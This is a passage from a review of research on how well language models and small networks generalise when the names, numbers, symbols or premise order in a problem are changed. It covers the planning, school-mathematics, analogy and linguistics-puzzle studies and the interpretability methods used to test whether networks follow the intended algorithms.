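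One of the sets consisted of random strings. With these names, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings into the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens, whereas it typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 for a renamed puzzle. Random strings were the easiest names for the model to decode, although they seem the strictest form of relabelling. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld.

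### How much of the planning gap remains

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains, and replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The tasks are much harder than those in *PlanBench*, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and couldn't run code or use other tools. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

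| Model | All tasks, original names | All tasks, random strings | Blocksworld, original names | Blocksworld, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The gap between results with the original names and with changed names has narrowed a great deal. When the names changed, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as the best of the three classical planners tested, which solved 234 and is unaffected by names.

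Some of the remaining difference may be chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with the original ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained four in a transport domain. Random names are unlikely to make planning easier, so results from single attempts probably vary by a few tasks per domain. A difference of 14 tasks in 360 is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on names, but GPT-5's loss of 53 is much harder to attribute to chance.

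Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, but never the other four. Disguising the domains lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in those it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition doesn't explain its high score.

The names still affected how much reasoning the models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may have prevented it from solving some of them. QwQ-32B's reasoning became more than four times as long under the original mystery names. A classical planner does the same work in either version, so the extra effort shows that a model isn't carrying out a procedure that ignores names. It doesn't by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut, because people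 would probably also slow down if they had to remember that "craves" means "is on top of".

A model can avoid much of this work if it has access to a planner, a program that can search for the solution whatever the names are. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) concerns models that write the problem as a formal file for a planner, with entries such as "craves a b". A good score in that setting shows that the model can translate renamed text accurately, but not that it can plan.

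*A2RBench* (2026) found a similar difference between models on abstract puzzles. Remapping the symbols lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 6.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models solved fewer than a third of the tasks overall, which limited how far their accuracy could fall.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school word problems, and its test questions are public. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In one version, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the question is how much a 60-minute call costs. The answer is 10 × $0.60 + 50 × $0.50 = $31. Another version could use different prices and durations, but the steps would be the same.

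Of the two changes, only new names count as relabelling, because new numbers can make a question harder, as in *VAR-MATH*. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore also tested each change separately. Average accuracy stayed close to the original score when only the names changed, and fell more when only the numbers changed. Even with the original numbers, some models answered a question correctly with one set of names and wrongly with another.

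With both changes, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 87% to 79.1%, and the small model Phi-2's fell from 53% to 41.4%. Scores for the strongest models of 2024 changed little. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%, and o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%. These models worked through the problems in text.

Later studies provide less evidence about newer reasoning models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models on the same 100 questions. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well, but Golsefid kept the original numbers, so the results can't be used to update the *GSM-Symbolic* comparison. A small gap in English may also hide larger ones in other languages. According to a summary on the website of Mila, a research institute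 in Quebec, MGSM-Pro applies the *GSM-Symbolic* method to nine languages, and performance dropped sharply in many languages with little training text when the digits changed.

#### Whether the drops are noise

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model's scores on the 50 new question sets differed from its score on the 100 original questions, which they treated as a fixed value. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the original score is also uncertain. If a model is right about 80% of the time, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of four percentage points. With a test that accounts for this uncertainty, several of the reported results were no longer statistically significant.

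Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem gets it right under every set of names, and someone who doesn't gets it wrong every time, so chance should play almost no part. They show that Gemma 2 9B doesn't behave like this, which is good evidence that its answers sometimes change with the names. But it doesn't settle whether the model is less accurate *on average* on the new questions, which is the question the significance tests addressed.

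Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original 25 models, all of them open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model gives each question its own difficulty, so 50 versions of one question don't count as 50 independent observations. In this analysis, the change in accuracy was significant for only eight of the 20 models. The other 12 may still have a small drop in accuracy that 100 original questions are too few to detect reliably.

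#### Whether the new numbers are harder

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range had not grown significantly. They measured how many of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers were correct, which was 98.9% on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a solution takes four calculations, that difference alone would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, compared with a total drop of about eight.

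When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They then prompted the models to write a short Python program, which an interpreter ran. With the interpreter doing the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer significantly affected any of the models, and the drop remained significant for only one, by a very narrow margin.

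Running code helps separate arithmetic errors from reasoning errors, but it also changes the format of the answer. To check the effect of this change, Długosz and colleagues reworded the example solutions without asking for code. Phi-2's drop remained significant with the reworded examples but not with code, which suggests that arithmetic was its main weakness. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the standard prompt, and the size of the numbers explained little or none of it. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two drops to patterns learned from training data.

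### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb and co-authors argued that large language models develop a general ability to solve such analogies. Critics answered that the models might be relying only on familiar letter sequences.

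A *Response* (2023) to Webb and co-authors put this to the test by giving GPT-3 and human participants the alphabet in a random order. Its first twelve letters were:

x y l k w b f z t n j r

If x y l k becomes x y l w, then z t n j should become z t n r, because r follows j in this alphabet. The rule is the same as before, but the solver has to look up the order of the letters instead of recalling it.

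In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was by moving 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with other symbols. They gave the analogy problems to people and GPT models, and found that the models did worse with altered alphabets than with the standard one.

One objection is that the models may not have understood the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell checked this by asking which letter comes after or before a given one, and the models were generally accurate. This control shows that a model can look up a single letter, but an analogy may need several lookups. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, four in a row succeed only about 81% of the time.

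In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and co-authors argued in reply that GPT-4 had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list, especially when the rule moved a letter by two places instead of one. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people did when it could write and run code to count, but did significantly worse without code.

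The code only helps with counting. The model still has to work out how the first string changed and write a program that applies the same change, so the result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in a shuffled alphabet. But the people in the comparison solved the problems without code, so the critics were also right that GPT-4's unaided performance depended on the familiar alphabet more than a general procedure should.

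Comparing models with people is the main control for the possibility that relabelled problems are harder for everyone. If people lose as much accuracy as the model, the drop is weak evidence of a problem specific to the model. The control is imperfect because a person can move a finger along a printed alphabet, while a language model has to keep track of its place through attention or in the text it writes. There appear to be no scores on these problems for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning without code has closed the gap with people.

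### Linguistics puzzles with altered spelling

Linguistics olympiads give contestants a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and ask them to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The LingOly benchmark has 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles set by the UK olympiad, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). Most of the languages have few speakers or none, but a language model may already know some of them, such as Italian, and translate without working out the grammar.

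LingOly-TOO (2025) changes the spelling to make such knowledge less useful. *Think Fast* (2026) uses the benchmark to estimate how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning. It explains that experts designed the changes. This requires expertise because many renamings would destroy the puzzle.

In an invented language, "kata" might mean dog and "katami" dogs, while "selun" means bird and "selunimi" birds. The plural ending is -mi after a vowel and -imi after a consonant, so if "poru" means house, "porumi" means houses. A consistent respelling could turn the five given words into "bogo", "bogole", "kirat", "kiratele" and "zuna". The ending is now -le after a vowel and -ele after a consonant, so the answer is "zunale". The puzzle can still be solved because the respelling replaced vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. Swapping letters at random could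 hide the difference between the two endings.

Respelling a puzzle keeps its logic and English translations, so it tests reliance on memory more cleanly than changing the whole text does. But new spellings can also split into different tokens. The model might receive the original plural ending as a separate token, while the respelled ending might be divided or merged with part of the stem. The score could then drop because of the different tokens, even if the model never knew the language. Testing several respellings of each puzzle shows how much the result depends on a particular split. Puzzles in languages the model doesn't know are another control, because a drop on those can't come from losing knowledge of the language.

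People may also need longer when words look stranger. *Think Fast* bases its human times on estimates by four medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad, ranging from 8 minutes for the easiest puzzles to 75 for the hardest. It gives every respelled version the same time as the original. This is reasonable for a language the solver has never seen, but not for Italian, because a solver who knows it can skip most of the work.

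### Shuffled premises

Reordering avoids several of these problems because it keeps the same sentences, words and total length. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) shuffled the premises of logic problems without changing the answer. Models did best when the premises came in the order a proof uses them. Accuracy fell by more than 30% when models had to go back and forth through the text. The study also found that order affected performance on R-GSM, a set of school mathematics problems with reordered sentences.

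Neither lost meaning nor unfamiliar names can explain this drop. The shuffled problems may still be harder to follow, because the solver has to search for the next useful premise. People also prefer premises in the order they are used, but the study concludes that language models are much more affected by premise order. It mentions the models' left-to-right design, their training objective and the mix of training data as possible causes, but doesn't test them against each other.

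These results concern models from 2024 or earlier. A reasoning model can restate the premises in a useful order before it draws conclusions, much as the scratch tokens in Alur and colleagues' construction let a network restore a shuffled list. Testing whether this has removed the effect would require running the same shuffled problems on newer models, with and without written reasoning.

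## Whether a correct answer comes from the intended algorithm

Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and moves each one left past any larger items. Selection sort finds the smallest item, swaps it into first place and repeats this with the rest. Given 3 2 1, the first change insertion sort makes produces 2 3 1, while the first change selection sort makes produces 1 2 3. Every correct sorting method ends with the same list, so tests that compare only outputs, including relabelling and reordering tests, can't show which method a network has learned.

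Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, set out the usual reasoning from behaviour to procedure as an argument with three premises:

1. A certain rule describes the task.
2. The network succeeds at the task.
3. The network would fail if it had not internalised the rule.

The third premise is needed to conclude that the network has internalised the rule. They argue that earlier studies assumed this premise without evidence of how well a network could do without learning the rule.

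Their own experiments show how much the result of a relabelling test can depend on the training data. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained transformer, on several tasks with letters, including deciding whether a list contains a repeat. When they trained it on ten letters and tested it on ten others, it recognised 96% of the lists with a repeat and 100% of those without. They then trained it with one set of letters in every list with a repeat and the other set in every list without, and swapped the sets for the test. T5 recognised only 8% of the lists with a repeat and 10% of those without, so it had mostly learned to judge by the letters. Even when 10% of the training examples broke this link, the figures were only 30% and 10%. A network that judged by the letters alone would still have been right on the other 90% of the training examples.

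Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that even T5's success on new letters has two possible explanations. The model may have stored an abstract rule, or it may compare the embeddings of two letters number by number, which is also a correct method. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Three ways to look inside

To find out which procedure a network follows, researchers have to examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can do this in three ways:

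- *Decoding intermediate states* means applying the network's own output layer to its activity at an earlier step, to see what answer it would give.
- *Probing* means training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activity.
- *Intervening* means changing the activity and observing whether the answer changes as expected.

Todd and colleagues found the copying head in their network through interventions.

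### Lists that were sorted too early

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) decodes the intermediate states of the standard network for the CLRS benchmark. The network is trained on final answers and on "hints", which record the algorithm's state after each step and should encourage the network to reproduce those steps. For a list of 16 items, insertion sort takes 15 steps, each of which puts one more item in its place.

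Over 1,000 training steps, the network's error on the final answers fell sharply, but its error on the hints hardly improved. The researchers then gave it 64 lists and applied the output layer after every step of its computation. The output was already a sorted list for 5 of them at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10.

Insertion sort can't normally finish so early. After four steps it has sorted only the first five items, and the other eleven haven't moved. It finished at step 14 for five of the 64 lists and at step 15 for the rest. It can finish at step 14 only if the last item is already the largest, which is true of about one random list in 16.

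The network therefore probably learned another way to sort the list, which is not in itself an error. At each step, every item in this network can exchange information with every other item, and the network outputs a pointer from each item to the one that should come before it. It could find an item's predecessor in one step by selecting the largest of the items smaller than it. That method would be correct for lists of any length, although it isn't insertion sort.

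Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the behaviour shortcut learning, but acknowledge that early answers don't show which procedure produced them. They also note that the output layer isn't normally used at these steps. That layer might do some of the sorting itself, because the items' values are available from the start. The rise from 5 sorted lists to 32 within two steps suggests that the network's own steps contribute too.

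These tests used only 16-item lists and a short training run. They don't show whether longer training would make the network follow the hints more closely, or whether its own method would work on longer lists.

### A network restricted to the algorithm's steps

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then designed a network with much less freedom to reach the answer in another way. Each item has one of six states, such as "the item now being inserted" or "no current role". After every step, the network must convert its activity back into these states, so it can carry forward only the states and the values. Items exchange information mainly with their neighbours, and the input indicates which of two neighbours is larger. The network has to learn only when to swap two values and how to update the states.

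Because the states are explicit, the researchers could compare them with those of insertion sort. They trained the network on lists of 16 items and tested it on lists of 16, 64 and 128. At every length, 100% of the states, values and final lists were correct. This is much better evidence that the network performs insertion sort than correctly sorted lists alone would be.

When one insertion ends, the next item has to start moving, but it may be too far away to receive that information through its neighbours. The network therefore has an extra node that collects information from the whole list and sends it to every item. Without a training target for this node, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at the training length. It reached 100% only when the researchers also trained the node to predict whether the current insertion would continue or end.

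The network had the information in both cases but didn't learn to use it when trained on the states and values alone. The perfect scores show that this design can learn insertion sort when its designers supply the comparisons, the states and the stopping points, but they are not evidence that a network would discover the algorithm without that help.

### Group structure that the training data don't label

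Probing can also test for knowledge that a task doesn't explicitly require. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to combine two elements of a group, with a fixed token for each element. They then tested whether the networks had also learned general facts about the group.

One such fact is commutativity, which means that the order of the two elements doesn't matter. For addition modulo 100, the researchers measured how often a network gave the same answer, right or wrong, to swapped pairs such as 30 + 40 and 40 + 30. They compared this with agreement on pairs that only share a sum, such as 30 + 40 and 20 + 50. This comparison is needed because even a perfect lookup table would give matching answers to both kinds of pair. During training, agreement was higher and rose faster for swapped pairs. The network's internal activity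 was also more similar for swapped pairs.

Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one. Part of the similarity may arise because 30 + 40 and 40 + 30 contain the same tokens, and a transformer uses the same embedding for a token in either place. Dihedral groups, where ab and ba often differ, would have been a useful control, but they analysed only cyclic groups here.

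The networks showed no sign of treating the identity element (0 in addition) as special. Accuracy on sums containing 0 rose in step with overall accuracy, and no network could reliably add 0 to a number that never appeared in training. This second test is weak evidence because a network may fail on an unseen number, as in Marcus's copying task, regardless of how it treats 0.

Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a property that simplifies many cases. Commutativity applies to every sum modulo 100, but the rule that adding 0 changes nothing applies to only 199 of the 10,000 sums. In a group of ten elements, the equivalent rule for the identity applies to 19 of the 100 products. This may be one reason why Todd and colleagues' network, which trained on such small groups, did learn a separate mechanism for the identity.

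#### Subgroups

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the even numbers under addition modulo 100. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of the network's activity with a threshold, to detect when both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. As a control, they also trained probes on random sets of the same size. A probe may succeed on any set by learning its members individually, so only the difference between the subgroup and random-set scores is evidence of group structure.

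The probes generally did much better on subgroups than on random sets, but the results varied between training runs. Some networks predicted products accurately even though their probes did little better than guessing. On the permutations of five items, the probes tended to miss one subgroup in transformers that learned the task within 20 to 50 epochs, but to detect it in those that took more than 100.

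The rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found in their network may explain such differences. Modulo 100, a circle with frequency 50 puts all the even numbers at one point and all the odd numbers at the opposite point. A probe could easily detect the even numbers in a network that uses this frequency. Another network could add just as accurately with other frequencies, which don't separate even from odd so simply.

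### Permutations of more items than in training

An output test can provide stronger evidence if the test problems are larger than the training problems. In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained a transformer to work out the result of a series of swaps. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns 1 2 3 into 2 1 3 and then 2 3 1.

Each training example involved at most 10 of 25 places, and the test examples could involve all 25. Test accuracy was close to 100%. The researchers had randomly relabelled the places in each training example, so the test contained no unfamiliar symbols. Training and test examples all had 24 swaps. The test therefore shows that the network can handle more places at once, but not that it can handle new symbols or longer series of swaps.

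In a second experiment, only neighbouring places could swap. The researchers could not relabel the places at random, because neighbours such as 3 and 4 could become 3 and 9. They first shifted all the places in an example by the same amount, but networks trained this way did poorly on larger problems. The researchers suspect the network learned only the smaller problem and how to locate it. When they divided the places into several blocks and shifted each block separately, a network trained on at most 10 places reached nearly 100% on 16.

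Petschack and colleagues leave open whether the networks found a general algorithm. They compared the learned embeddings and found that the tokens for "swap i and j" and "swap j and i" matched, as they should, because both describe the same swap. This match doesn't show how the network combines 24 swaps. The network has only five transformer blocks, so it can't simply carry out one swap per block.

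### Symbol processing in a pretrained language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that lets a pretrained model handle arbitrary symbols. They used random English tokens to give Llama 3 70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and the first two tokens of a third. The model supplied the missing token correctly 95% of the time.

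They propose that different attention heads carry out three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the tokens in each example and represent the last one by its role, A or B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token with that role in the unfinished example.

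To identify the first kind of head, they used pairs of examples such as "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which has role A in the first and role B in the second. They transplanted the activity at this last token from one prompt into the other. For some early heads, this shifted the model's prediction towards the answer that fits the other pattern. The transplanted activity must have carried the role, because the token was the same in both prompts.

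The researchers also removed the heads with the largest effects, and for each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. The model therefore depends on the heads they identified, though this alone doesn't prove that each kind does exactly what its name suggests.

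The outputs of the first two kinds of head depended mainly on the role but also partly on the token, so the roles are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a language model's reasoning is sensitive to content that shouldn't affect it. Their evidence comes from one model and one simple task. The transplant experiments used only prompts the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its errors.

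Li and Webb found a partly different mechanism in the small transformers they trained on the same patterns. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. They applied the pattern by transforming the activity at the last token differently for ABA and ABB. Two networks can therefore both complete patterns of arbitrary tokens but share only one stage of the computation.

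The variety of training patterns also mattered. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, swapping average activity in Li and Webb's experiment changed the answer as expected in 5% of cases after training on two patterns, and in 95% after training on ten longer ones.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from a network's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this doesn't show that the network's answers depend on the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that a probe had found and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how much the task depended on the property.

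A linear probe can also fail when the information it is looking for is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether a linear probe can extract it. For example, if a network's activations contain two bits as separate numbers, those numbers determine the XOR of the bits, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. A nonlinear probe can get all four right by computing XOR itself, so its success isn't evidence that the network computed XOR.

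A linear probe can succeed by detecting something other than the intended property. Li and Webb controlled for this by training probes on one pattern, ABA or ABB, and testing them on the other. Suppose the unfinished example always contains "lamp" and "fork", in either order. In ABA prompts, "lamp" is the answer exactly when it has role A, so a probe trained to predict whether "lamp" is the answer could be detecting either its role or the answer. In ABB prompts, "lamp" is the answer exactly when it has role B, so testing the probe on them shows which it detects. Probes on the first five of the network's 12 layers always followed the role, while those on the last five always followed the answer.

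In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probes with interventions on the same network. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten shapes in an image, which it did without error. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it reads the final count. In the last layers, probes could predict the count from the tokens for the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image no longer changed the answer. The network had probably already passed the information it needed to the summary token.

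In the middle layers, by contrast, probes predicted the count much less accurately from the tokens for the shapes, but transplanting those tokens could change the answer. When the token for one shape was taken from an image with two shapes and inserted at the same place in an image with only that shape, the network's count rose from one to two. A researcher using only probes would have underestimated how much these tokens affected the answer in the middle layers and overestimated their effect in the last layer.

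Interventions can be hard to interpret too. In another test, the researchers transplanted the token for a rectangle from an image with four shapes into an image with only the rectangle. The count rose from one to two, but never to four. The token influenced the answer but didn't carry an accurate count, so Huang and Chang recommend using probes and interventions together.

Relabelling can make an intervention more informative. Li and Webb measured the averages for their swap on one set of prompts, then tested the swap on prompts with newly drawn tokens, so its effect couldn't depend on the original tokens.
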